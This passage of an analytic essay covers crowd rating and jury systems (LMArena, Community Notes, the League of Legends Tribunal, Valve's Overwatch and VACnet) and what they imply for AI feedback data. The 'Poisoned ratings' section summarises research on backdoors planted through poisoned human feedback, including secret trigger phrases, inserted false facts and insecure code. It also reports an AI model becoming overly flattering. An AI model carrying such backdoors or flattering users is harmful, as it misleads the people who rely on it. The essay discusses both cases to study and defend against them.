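*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, described another way to gain an advantage without faking a vote. LMArena let companies test unreleased models privately and then publish the one that did best. Meta tested 27 variants in the months before it released Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking.

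Private testing helps a company partly through luck. Suppose it tests 27 equally good variants and each receives 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. On a scale where 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning, each score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The luckiest of the 27 will on average score two standard errors too high, or about 13 points. After that variant receives another 27,000 votes, its advantage shrinks to just over one point. But if one variant pleases LMArena's voters more, perhaps because it is chattier, that advantage will remain after more votes.

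Llama 4 shows how large that second effect can be. Meta advertised the second-place result of an experimental version it had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, tightened its policies and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

LMArena replied that *The Leaderboard Illusion* contained factual errors, that LMArena's policy on private testing was public and that some companies had more tests because they had submitted more models. It accepted a suggestion to change how it chooses models for comparison, and in May 2025 it made its default ranking adjust for the length and formatting of answers. These changes make the ranking fairer, but the number of private attempts still affects how much a first score means.

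### Poisoned ratings

A manipulated leaderboard misleads the people who read it. Manipulated training labels change the model itself.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested whether a dishonest rater could teach a model to behave harmfully whenever a secret phrase appeared. Poisoning 0.5% of the training data cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the phrase was present. Reliably corrupting the final language model took more poisoned data, about 5% of the total.

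Under random assignment, the 500 colluders in the earlier example would still supply exactly 0.5% of labels, so it doesn't make a small group harmless. It does help if the developer also writes the prompts. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the attacker could put the secret phrase into the data because they wrote prompts as well as rating answers. Raters who only judge answers to the developer's prompts can't do this.

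Users of a public chatbot, however, write their own prompts. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues showed that training an open model on one user's approving and disapproving ratings could insert false facts into it and make it more likely to write insecure code. A large company's model learns from far more people, which should dilute one user's effect on common subjects. But on an obscure subject, that user might be the only person giving feedback.

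Community Notes faces the same risk now that X's main AI writer learns from its ratings, much as Li and colleagues proposed. A group that influenced enough ratings could affect future notes as well as the ones it rated.

### Defences and the honest users they hurt

Every defence against collusion also affects people who agree for honest reasons. The cheapest defences tend to affect them least.

Random assignment adds almost no work for developers because they have to distribute tasks anyway. But it hinders people who have a good reason to focus on the same case. If fifty nurses notice that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, random assignment will send most of them to other subjects. They need another way to raise the problem, such as an appeal.

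Delaying results until voting closes keeps an organised group from seeing how many more votes it needs. X publishes its ratings with a 48-hour delay, which also makes it harder for outsiders to track an attack as it happens. On a social network, delay hurts honest raters because a false post keeps spreading after they have agreed on a correction. Delay matters much less in AI training, where labels may go unused for weeks.

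Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive but don't stop real people from coordinating. They exclude people without a suitable phone number and can mistake families or colleagues who share a connection for one person. They can also be dangerous where a government punishes critics. The Oversight Board therefore advised Meta to stay out of repressive countries until it could show that it protected contributors' privacy.

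Correlation tests detect accounts that vote alike too often. X says it prevents abnormally correlated ratings from helping a note become Helpful, and Social Media Today describes this as treating those ratings as if they came from one user. Taken literally, X's wording covers attempts to publish a note but not attempts to hide one, although hiding a note is easier than publishing one.

These tests can flag many innocent people. Suppose 1,000 honest raters have similar opinions, and any two of them agree on 80% of cases. The chance that a particular pair votes identically on 20 cases is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Among 1,000 people there are 499,500 pairs, so around 5,800 pairs would have identical records without anyone colluding. It is safer to compare each pair with others who hold similar views, and to look at timing as well as votes. Even then, flagged raters should be investigated further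 before they are penalised.

Limiting each rater's influence has a bigger drawback, because the developer loses some useful judgments. X recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and asks for more ratings if a note's score is then too low. This protects against a few very busy accounts, but it can delay notes in a small language where a handful of dedicated people do most of the rating. Limiting a whole group's influence is harsher, because a developer who counts fifty similar raters as one person would also count fifty pharmacists who independently spot the same error as one.

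Rollback is the most expensive defence, because the developer has to remove the suspect labels, refit the reward model and repeat the training that depended on it. The developer can do this only if it has kept earlier versions and recorded who supplied each label. Returning to an earlier model is much quicker. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. No brigade was involved, so a test for collusion would not have detected the problem.

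Removing too many votes can do more damage than a brigade does. Suppose 800 honest raters compare two answers, and 450 prefer A while 350 prefer B. A brigade then adds 200 votes for A, raising its share from 56% to 65%. If the developer deletes those 200 votes along with 150 honest votes for A that look similar, A's share falls to 46%. B now wins, although most honest raters preferred A.

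## Measuring accuracy and detecting drift in the standard

A developer who deletes suspicious votes, or changes a jury in any other way, needs to know whether the verdicts improved. Platforms have tried to show this by measuring how often jurors agree with one another, how often they agree with staff or experts, and what happens after their verdicts. These measures can conflict, because jurors can agree on a wrong verdict and a correct verdict can come too late to help.

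### What the game companies reported

In 2013, while Overwatch was in beta, Valve said that investigators had found disruptive behaviour in 90% of cases involving heavily reported players, and that most of these decisions were unanimous. According to PCGamesN's *Counter-Strike*, Valve also mixed in test cases, including recordings of professional players, and investigators correctly dismissed every one.

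The test cases are better evidence than the unanimity because Valve knew the right answers, but it didn't publish the number of cases. If a jury makes no mistakes in n test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the usual 95% limit), which is 10% after 30 cases and 1% after 300. The test cases also covered only innocent players, so they don't measure how many cheaters went unpunished. Sportskeeda later listed five professionals whom Overwatch had banned and wrote that false bans do occur, but a few famous cases aren't enough to estimate an error rate.

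Riot's best evidence is the four-week check in which staff overturned only two verdicts. Lin's post about it, which Moobeat reproduced, doesn't give the number of cases. If staff saw each verdict before reviewing the case, they may also have been inclined to accept the verdict.

Riot has also said that its staff and the jurors agreed about 80% of the time. How good that is depends on how often they punished. In the Tribunal's first year, when jurors punished 51% of the accused, two groups punishing at that rate at random would have agreed on half the cases. In North America in April 2013, when the rate was 80.9%, they would have agreed on 69%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

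kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement that chance would produce. Agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.60 at the first rate and 0.35 at the second.

Lin's assurance that no well-behaved player had been permanently banned is weak evidence that jurors judged individual cases accurately, because a player had to go before the Tribunal about five times to be permanently banned. If jurors wrongly punished innocent players 20% of the time, independently in each case, an innocent player who faced five cases would have only about a 1 in 3,100 chance of losing all of them.

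### Are Community Notes accurate?

Researchers outside X have checked the accuracy of its Community Notes. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* describes a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines from December 2022 to December 2023. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. Of the notes, 49% cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed research, 44% cited moderately credible ones such as major news outlets, and 7% relied on sources such as blogs and tabloids. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* gives the sample size as 205 notes, so 0.5% is a single note.

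This is strong evidence about one subject in one year. One of the researchers said that the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation", so the result may not apply to harder disputes. Studies that compare notes with professional fact-checks have a different weakness, which is that some notes link to a fact-check and will naturally agree with it. De la Fuente and colleagues cite a finding that fact-checking organisations were the third most common source in notes.

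*Fact-check?* (2026) also looked at posts without notes, using 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok, the chatbot on X, to check. A note appeared on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Most of the difference came from the note writers, who proposed notes on 25.4% of the posts judged inaccurate and 10.0% of those judged accurate, a ratio of 2.5. Raters then approved a note on 27.5% of the posts with proposed notes that Grok had judged inaccurate and 15.5% of those it had judged accurate, a ratio of 1.8.

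Some of the notes on accurate posts were probably useful, since 37.4% of those displayed addressed framing, missing context or side details without disputing the main claim. Grok is the weak point because its random mistakes would make the notes look less accurate than they are, whereas they would look more accurate if Grok had read them before giving its verdicts.

A jury can also judge each case accurately and still pick its targets unfairly. *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 218,382 English-language notes on posts from January 2023 to June 2024. Users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on X, according to the paper's abstract, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The objectivity of Community Notes?* (2025).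 Representation here is a count of users, so Republicans may still have posted more or had larger audiences.

Notes on Republicans' posts were rated helpful more often than notes on Democrats' posts (10% versus 7%). The reverse would be expected if contributors had simply been harassing Republicans. Some of the gap may have arisen after the notes were published, because *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that visible notes on posts by left-leaning authors were more likely to lose their status later. The evidence favours a real difference in how often the two sides shared misleading posts, but the figure of 2.3 does not measure it precisely.

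### What happened after the verdicts

Riot claimed higher rates of player reform over time. In December 2011, Ten Ton Hammer reported that 50% of punished players improved. Riot later put the figure at 74%. In 2015, Lin wrote that 91.6% of negative players never offended again after one reported penalty, according to MCV's *Incidences of homophobia, sexism and racism in League of Legends have fallen*.

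The figures of 50%, 70% and about 92% come from different interventions, so they don't show one jury getting better at its job. Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* reports that when Riot told punished players only what type of offence they had committed, 50% did nothing to earn another punishment within three months. Among players who also received a reform card, the share was 70%. The 92% figure comes from an automated system that responded within minutes, so it is not evidence for the Tribunal, although MCV presents it that way.

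Riot published no comparison with similar players it had not punished. Lin's research suggests that many of them would also have stopped, because he found that most abuse came from ordinary players having a bad day. He also acknowledged that some banned players open new accounts, and such a player would count as reformed unless Riot linked the accounts. The 20-point gain from reform cards is more convincing because both groups had been punished, but Scientific American doesn't say whether Riot assigned the cards at random.

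Studies of Community Notes have better comparisons. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023, 6,757 of which received a visible note. They compared each noted post with a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, choosing the weights so that the average matched the noted post's history until its note went up. Over the next 48 hours, noted posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than these averages.

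Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only 11.6%. That is about a quarter of the 46.1% drop after a note appeared, so roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened by then. The method assumes that, if no note had appeared, posts with successful notes would have kept spreading like posts with failed ones. As a check, the researchers pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier and found no false effect.

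Other estimates agree more on the direction of the effect than on its size. University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* estimates that notes reduced later reposts by 61.2%. X's own randomised test, which Slaughter and colleagues cite, found that individual users were 25–34% less likely to like or repost a post with a note. The Giessen study also found that users were 94.3% more likely to delete their own posts if they had a note, but University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* puts the increase at 32%.

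A visible note seems to do little to change the author's later behaviour. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) analysed almost 12 million posts and estimated that authors' overall posting changed by close to zero in the four weeks after a correction, with a margin of less than 3% either way. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found no meaningful change in how fast corrected users' followings grew. A note is a much milder penalty than a ban, so Riot may still have reformed some players, but these studies had comparison groups and found nothing close to a 50% improvement.

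These effects don't depend on the note being right. A persuasive false correction would presumably reduce sharing too, so a platform can't use falling reposts as proof that a note is accurate.

### How standards move

A jury that is accurate this year may judge the same case differently next year, for instance because the mix of cases has changed. Levari and colleagues showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked them to pick out the blue ones. At first, half the dots were blue. When the researchers cut the share to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers warned them about the effect or paid them to be consistent. In another experiment, people reviewing research proposals began to reject harmless ones as unethical proposals became rare.

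When the researchers instead made blue dots more common, people counted fewer shades as blue. So the effect that might have made Tribunal jurors more tolerant of mild insults exists, at least for colours.

Feedback can reverse the direction of drift. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that as examples of a category became rare, people without feedback widened the category, while people who got feedback after each decision became more reluctant to use it. Jurors might therefore miss rare offences if a platform tells them their results on gold cases, and see offences too readily if it doesn't.

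AI developers create this situation whenever a model improves. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers break a safety rule, and that raters flag 90% of those and 5% of the rest, or 22% of all answers. After more training, only 5% of answers break the rule. Raters still flag 90% of violations, but they have widened their idea of a violation and now also flag 12% of harmless answers. The share of answers flagged falls by only about a quarter, to 15.9%, even though violations have fallen by three-quarters.

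Expectations can also rise when members of a community set standards for one another. Wikipedia editors who want administrator powers have to win broad support in a public discussion. Burke and Kraut (2008), in *Taking Up the Mop*, report that about 75% of candidates succeeded until 2005, but 42% did in 2006 and 2007. By Wikipedia's count, 408 people became administrators in 2007 and 28 in 2012. The number of active editors fell by roughly a third over that period, which is far too little to explain the drop in new administrators.

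Voters may have had good reasons to ask more of candidates, since Wikipedia had become one of the world's most visited sites and a bad administrator was very hard to remove. But fewer good candidates may also have been willing to stand, and counts of successful candidacies can't separate that from a stricter standard. Since 2024, a petition by 25 editors can make an administrator stand again, so new voters judge some of the people who passed under the old standard. These administrators are a poor sample, though, because editors start petitions against administrators who have upset them.

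### Changes on Community Notes

Community Notes has changed its members, its incentives and its formula, often within months of each other. For most of its first two years, the programme had fewer than 1,000 active authors a month. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues count more than 20,000 by the end of 2023 and about 40,000 from the second half of 2024. The total then levelled off, but membership kept changing. Of authors who started in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Some of the newest authors are AI systems. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of notes between September 2025 and March 2026.

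The share of notes that reach Helpful status has been falling since May 2024. Worse notes, stricter raters, fewer ratings per note and changes to the formula could each cause that. Because X publishes its code and ratings, anyone can run an old version of the formula on new ratings to see how much of the fall comes from changes to the formula. But the published data don't show how today's raters would have judged notes from 2023.

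A steady average can hide a change in how people rate. When X replaced the supermajority rule with bridging in 2022, raters' average generosity barely moved. But Bertani and colleagues found that people who had rated both before and after the switch became somewhat less generous. The number of raters in the data had doubled, and the newcomers' ratings partly hid the shift.

Publishing a note also changes its jury. A larger and more divided group starts rating it, and the note can lose its visible status even though its wording hasn't changed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that 13,202 of 43,782 visible notes (30.2%) later lost that status. Notes received many more ratings once they became visible, with supportive ones from people who shared the writer's outlook and hostile ones from people who didn't. Notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear.

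### Drift or a change of mind?

Two research teams have studied similar shifts in Community Notes and drawn nearly opposite conclusions. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened after September 2022, when the programme began scoring contributors on their agreement with the final result. The share of raters on the majority side of the viewpoint scale rose from 58.4% to 63.1%, and the remaining minority moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and shared viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers conclude that minority raters were hiding their views to protect their scores.

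Bertani and colleagues found that raters' estimated positions became less polarised after the switch to bridging, and they treat this as a success. But one would expect a weaker link between viewpoint and rating whether people had become fairer or had started guessing the result.

Bertani and colleagues date the start of the decline to March 2022, six months before agreement scoring began, so the scoring can't have started the decline, though it may have strengthened it. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that established raters moved further than people who joined after the new rule, which fits their explanation. But the programme was also expanding quickly that autumn, and the notes may have become less partisan. Settling the matter would have required showing the old notes to the same raters again, with no score at stake.

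Communities should sometimes change their minds. A word that players once used as a joke may have become a slur, or new research may show that a drug combination is dangerous. In such cases people can usually say what changed, and will apply the new view to old cases when asked directly. If jurors have become harsher but can't give a reason, or return to their earlier verdict when they see the case outside the usual queue, the change is probably drift. Some changes are harder to classify, because a community may adopt a stricter view gradually and find its reasons later. A platform that always enforced the old standard would prevent this.

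### A test with repeated cases

The most direct way to detect a change is to put old cases before new jurors. A platform could do it as follows.

1. Save several hundred cases from a starting period, with everything jurors saw and the exact wording of the question. Include plenty of close ones, because a small shift in the standard rarely changes an obvious verdict.
2. In each later period, mix these cases unannounced into the ordinary queue, and give them only to jurors who haven't seen them. Remove dates and other signs of age. At 2% of the queue, 600 repeated cases require 30,000 cases in total.
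3. Record the results separately for long-serving jurors and newcomers, so that one group can't hide a change in the other.
4. Give some of the repeated cases to a further group in a batch with a fixed mix of mild and serious offences. If the standard has moved in the live queue but not in this batch, the mix of cases is the likely cause.
5. Ask a panel to discuss the cases whose verdicts changed, without telling it which verdict is older. If the panel finds a good reason for the new one, write that reason into the rules. Otherwise, retrain the jurors with examples.

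Suppose jurors punished in 60% of the cases at first and 68% a year later, with one vote per case each time. If the platform treats the two sets of votes as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / n + 0.68 × 0.32 / n)

where n is the number of cases in each period. With 200 cases, this is 4.8 percentage points, so the rise of 8 points is about 1.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in ten. With 600 cases, the standard error is 2.8 points and the rise is about 2.9 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 270 times.

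A platform planning the test should also estimate how often it would miss a real change. If the true rise is 8 points and the alarm is set at two standard errors, the test would detect the rise only about 40% of the time with 200 cases and a little over 80% of the time with 600.

Using the same cases in both periods can make the test more sensitive, because it removes differences between the cases. The platform then looks only at cases where the vote changed. If 40 of 200 cases went from pardon to punish and 24 went the other way, the share of punish votes rose by the same 8 points as before, but the result is now (40 − 24) / √(40 + 24), or 2.0 standard errors instead of 1.7.

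Frequent testing creates false alarms. A platform that checks every month and reacts at two standard errors has about a 43% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. At three standard errors, the chance is about 3%, but a real change will take more cases or more months to detect.

### Moving standards in AI feedback

In AI training, the written rules often change. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a move from training models either to comply with a request or to refuse it to rewarding the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. A rater might have preferred a flat refusal to a careful partial answer about a laboratory chemical under the old approach, but might choose the partial answer under the new one. Both labels are correct under the rules that applied at the time. If a developer trains one reward model on both without recording which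 rules applied, the model learns an unintended average of the two policies.

Raters can also change their criteria while the document stays the same. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs with a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but worked out some of those criteria only by grading. The researchers call this criteria drift. For example, a rater might begin by checking facts, notice after fifty answers that many open with flattery, and start marking those down. The first fifty labels would then follow a different standard from the rest.

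A practice round whose labels don't count would catch much of this. The developer can also show raters some of their early examples again at the end of the job. It should expect some reversals, since *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2023) found that annotators contradicted their own earlier labels about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Reversals in both directions are mostly noise, but if nearly all of a rater's reversals make the label harsher, the rater's standard has probably moved.

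Old preference data cause problems even when nobody's standard has changed. Labels from 2022 mostly compare answers by much weaker models, where the better answer often won because the other was nonsense. A reward model trained on them has few examples from which to learn the difference between a good answer and an excellent one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on new prompts written by people. They scored about 20 points lower on average than on the earlier version of the benchmark. The new test was deliberately harder, with four answers to choose from instead of two, so the age of the data explains at most part of the drop. Still, a high score on familiar comparisons was a poor guide to performance on new ones.

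Before reusing old data, a developer can have current raters rejudge a few hundred of the old comparisons under the current rules. If most of the changed judgments are in one subject, such as medical advice, only that subject's labels need replacing. This takes much less work than replacing the whole dataset, but it can't add difficult comparisons that the old data lacks.

The hardest problem arises when models surpass their judges. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI asked physicians to write ideal answers to health questions, in some cases showing them models' answers. The physicians improved on answers from September 2024 models but not on those from April 2025 models. This meant a developer could no longer assume that a physician's edit was an improvement. It doesn't mean the models were better doctors, because other physicians had written the scoring rubric and writing long chatbot answers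 isn't a doctor's normal work.

The repeated-case test would not detect a decline in raters' accuracy on new answers. Raters might catch 90% of the errors in a fixed set of old answers every year, while catching fewer and fewer of the subtler errors in new ones. Their labels would then be getting worse even though their standard had stayed the same. To detect this, a developer needs new cases whose correct answers it can establish without the raters, such as calculations that a program can check or forecasts whose outcomes are now known. It can then track how often raters are right about the newest model's answers. Many expert questions can't be checked this way, and for those a stable agreement rate may only show that the raters all miss the same errors.

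## Training a model on the verdicts

If all the raters miss the same errors, a model trained on their labels will learn to miss them too. Riot Games and Valve trained models on the verdicts of their player juries. Riot's model stayed in use after the jury closed. Valve's model also chose cases for the jury, and a later version penalises players without a jury.

### Predicting the Tribunal's verdicts

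Blackburn and Kwak wanted to know whether software could take over some of the work of the League of Legends Tribunal. They described each of their 1.46 million cases with 534 features, such as how often the accused had died, how many teammates had reported them and how many messages they had sent. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the jurors' verdict.

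The paper put the model's success at about 80% for telling guilty players from innocent ones, and about 88% for picking out players whom jurors had overwhelmingly pardoned. These figures are AUCs (areas under the curve) of 0.799 and 0.881, not shares of correct verdicts. An AUC of 0.799 means that if you pick one punished case and one pardoned case at random, the model gives the punished one the higher score 79.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. A program that punished everyone would have matched 80.9% of the North American verdicts, but its AUC would be only 0.5 because it would give every case the same score.

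The model was worse at recognising overwhelming punishments, with an AUC of 0.746, mainly because those cases looked much like the ones that a smaller majority had punished. Blackburn and Kwak thought recognising pardons mattered more, because a wrongly punished player may quit the game, while a wrongly pardoned one can come before the jury again if they keep offending.

They also suggested that the model could replace the jury "with no real sacrifice in accuracy", since Riot's staff had agreed with the jurors only about 80% of the time. This argument compares the model's AUC with a rate of agreement, and the AUC measures how well the model predicted the jurors' verdicts, not the staff's. Even if the model had matched 80% of the jurors' verdicts, its agreement with the staff could have been from 60% to 100%. If the model's disagreements with the jurors were unrelated to the jurors' disagreements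 with the staff, it would have been 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

### Why clear verdicts made better training data

Riot labeled each verdict as having a majority, a strong majority or an overwhelming majority, but didn't disclose the thresholds. Blackburn and Kwak trained a separate model on each kind of case. The model trained on overwhelming majorities did best on every test, including predicting the narrow verdicts. Training on strong majorities worked nearly as well, but training on narrow ones was considerably worse.

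A narrow verdict is a poor training label because it depends heavily on who happened to vote. If 52% of all possible jurors would punish a player, a jury of 101 would still pardon the player about a third of the time. If 90% would punish, a jury of that size would practically never pardon the player.

An AI developer could use this result to train a checker for a stated safety rule, starting with the answers on which raters agree and sending the close ones to people, as Blackburn and Kwak proposed for the Tribunal. But dropping every disputed comparison from a dataset about tone or politics would be a mistake, because a 52–48 split on those subjects may accurately measure what people want, and a model trained without such splits will be overconfident.

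The researchers also tested the North American model on cases from Western Europe. It recognised overwhelming pardons about as well as it had in North America, but predicted ordinary verdicts less well. Jurors in the two regions seem to agree on who is clearly innocent, but less on how bad behaviour must be to warrant punishment. Language differences may also have contributed, because the model measured tone with a list of English words. More than 99% of the European cases contained at least one of these words, but Korean chat contained almost no English, so the tone measure was useless there. A model's success in one new region is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another, especially if the language is different.

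Blackburn and Kwak expected players to adapt. An abusive player might sarcastically write "Wow, you are a great player!", and someone dying on purpose might damage a few opponents first to look sincere. Sarcasm only changes the wording of the abuse, but the researchers saw a benefit in the second trick, because a saboteur who damages opponents does less harm to the team.

Riot later built its own system. SiliconANGLE's *How League of Legends fights player abuse with machine learning* (2015) reports that after roughly 100 million Tribunal votes, the company used machine learning to identify which words and behaviours players considered negative. Jeffrey Lin credited a combination of machine learning, game design and community policies with reducing abuse to 2% of matches. How much the model contributed is unknown, and the 2% figure depends on how Riot counted abuse. If Riot used the same software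 to count it, the total would leave out insults the software had not learned to recognise.

Closing the Tribunal also ended Riot's supply of new verdicts. Players keep inventing insults, and after that Riot had to learn about new ones from reports or its own staff.

### How Overwatch trained VACnet

Valve kept its jury while it trained a model. Overwatch replays showed only the suspect's point of view and skipped ahead whenever the suspect died. Fandom's *Overwatch* lists the four charges as aim assistance, vision assistance (such as seeing through walls), other outside help, and griefing (sabotaging your own team). Players convicted of cheating permanently lost access to Valve's servers, while griefers got a temporary ban.

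The most detailed account of how Valve combined the votes is Edgegap's *Anti Cheat Deep Dive*, which summarises a 2018 talk by the Valve programmer John McDonald. Valve used naive Bayes, which starts with the odds that a suspect is cheating and multiplies them by a factor for each vote. Valve convicted only when the result reached about 99.8% certainty. If investigators convict 70% of cheaters and 5% of honest players, each vote to convict multiplies the odds by 0.70 / 0.05, or 14. If the odds start even, two such votes raise them to 196 to 1, or 99.5% certainty, and three raise them to 2,744 to 1, or 99.96%.

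According to Edgegap, convictions typically reached 99.999% certainty. In the example, five votes to convict would be enough to reach that level. But the method is "naive" because it assumes that investigators make mistakes independently, so it will still produce near-certainty if one unusually lucky round fools all five.

In February 2017, Valve said it wanted a model it could train "and continuously retrain" to tell cheats from very skilled players, as quoted in MCV's *The fight against cheaters continues*. An early version of the model, which became VACnet, was already sending cases to Overwatch, according to PC Gamer's *Valve wants to take a 'machine learning' approach to Counter-Strike anti-cheat*. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* describes the version McDonald presented a year later.

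1. For each shot, the system recorded the weapon, the distance, whether the shot hit, and how the player's aim moved from half a second before the shot to a quarter of a second after it.
2. It took 140 of these shots from eight rounds of play.
3. VACnet estimated the chance that a juror who saw them would convict.
4. If the chance was high, VACnet sent the case to Overwatch, where it joined the cases that came from players' reports.
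5. Investigators judged the case, and Valve used the verdict the next time it trained VACnet.

VACnet was therefore predicting what a juror would do, just as a reward model predicts how a human rater would judge a response. Valve began with aimbots, software that aims for the player, because the evidence appears at a predictable moment. WIN.gg's *Valve used Overwatch to train machines to combat CSGO cheating* reports that soon after Valve introduced the model, investigators suddenly found their queues full of "spin botters", whose cheating is especially obvious.

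Retraining took about six hours, according to Edgegap, so McDonald could describe the system in public without worrying much. If cheats changed how they moved the aim, investigators could still recognise them, and the investigators' verdicts would train the next version of VACnet. In *Robocalypse Now*, the official summary of the talk, McDonald (2018) credited this approach with a hundredfold reduction in certain types of cheats.

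### What the conviction rates measure

McDonald told the audience that investigators convicted in 15–30% of the cases opened by player reports and 80–95% of those opened by VACnet. The conviction rate for VACnet's cases came close to 100% just after Valve had retrained the model on a new cheat, then fell as cheaters adapted.

VACnet saved the investigators a lot of work, but the conviction rate doesn't show how many cheaters it missed. Valve could have raised the rate by sending investigators only the most blatant cases. How a platform selects cases can greatly change the rate. In the 2013 beta, cases against heavily reported players had already produced a 90% conviction rate without VACnet.

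Suppose that 100,000 players include 2,000 cheaters. A model sends 1,000 players to the jury, of whom 900 are cheaters, and the jurors judge them all correctly. The conviction rate is 90%, but 1,100 cheaters, more than half, never reach the jury. If Valve trained only on these cases, the next version would get 900 more examples of cheaters the model could already detect and none of the 1,100 it missed.

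*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses an extreme version of this problem. If software sends police to the districts with the most recorded crime, and police mainly record crime where they go, the software can keep sending them to the same district regardless of the true crime rates.

McDonald stressed that VACnet supplemented player reports instead of replacing them, so investigators still saw cheats that the model had overlooked. The reports had a low conviction rate, but they were valuable partly because they were independent of VACnet. An AI developer has the same reason to keep accepting user complaints and appeals after a model has become good at finding bad answers.

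Organised groups could still corrupt both the verdicts and the model that learned from them. Gamepressure's *Cheater Ring in CS:GO Kept Itself Safe for Years While Banning Others* repeats a YouTuber's allegation that cheaters protected their friends in Overwatch, and also mass-reported opponents and convicted them. If this is true, Valve's training data would have contained honest players labelled as cheats and cheats labelled as honest. Nobody has shown how many verdicts this affected.

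### Acquitted cheaters as training data

Even an honest jury produces misleading labels if it needs a high standard of proof to convict. Suppose 500 cheaters and 500 honest players come before a jury that convicts 60% of the cheaters and 1% of the honest players.

| | Convicted | Acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaters | 300 | 200 |
| Honest players | 5 | 495 |
| Total | 305 | 695 |
| Wrong labels | 1.6% | 28.8% |

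The verdicts work well as bans, since only five innocent players are punished, but as training data they have errors concentrated in one label. A "cheater" label is almost always right, but 200 of the 695 players labelled "honest", or 29%, are cheaters. A model trained on these labels learns to treat "Insufficient Evidence" as a finding of honesty, which the jurors never made.

The damage depends on whether the jurors' misses are random. If they are, a model that learns the conviction rates perfectly will give every case the score

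s = 0.60 × q + 0.01 × (1 − q)

where q is the true probability that the player is cheating. The developer can work backwards with q = (s − 0.01) / 0.59. A score of 50% corresponds to a probability of 83%, so the model is too cautious but still ranks players correctly. Elkan and Noto (2008) worked out a similar correction in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* for the case where nobody is ever wrongly convicted.

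In practice, the jury's misses are unlikely to be random, because subtle cheating is harder to see. Imagine that 300 of the cheaters use blatant aimbots and the jury convicts 95% of them, while 200 subtly use hacks to see through walls and the jury convicts 7.5%. The total is still 300 convictions. A model that imitates this jury perfectly gives the subtle cheaters a score of 7.5%, which the formula converts to an 11% probability of cheating, even though all of them are cheating. A threshold low enough to catch them reliably would also flag ordinary suspects, and more labels from the same jury wouldn't fix this.

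FastML's *How to solve the cheaters problem in Counter Strike*, a blog post last revised in full in January 2020, argues that this is what happened with Overwatch. A cheater can turn the software on for a few shots and play badly for the rest of the round, which leaves the investigator in doubt. The post's only evidence is its writer's experience of the game, but the reasoning is sound. The post proposes that investigators choose a percentage instead of one of two verdicts.

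Models can learn from percentages with almost no change. If y is the juror's estimate and P is the model's, the usual penalty becomes

−[y × ln(P) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − P)]

and the push on the model's score is y − P. Suppose that the model puts the chance of cheating at 40% and the investigator agrees. With a percentage label, the push is zero. If the investigator has to record "Insufficient Evidence" and Valve counts that as zero, the label pushes the model down by 0.40, although the two had agreed.

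Valve can't recover investigators' doubts from old votes. If ten investigators each think a suspect is 70% likely to be cheating, all ten should vote "Insufficient Evidence", and the suspect's record will look the same as a plainly innocent player's. Investigators could give percentages instead, but one person's 70% may be another's 90%, so a developer would need cases with known answers to put raters on a common scale.

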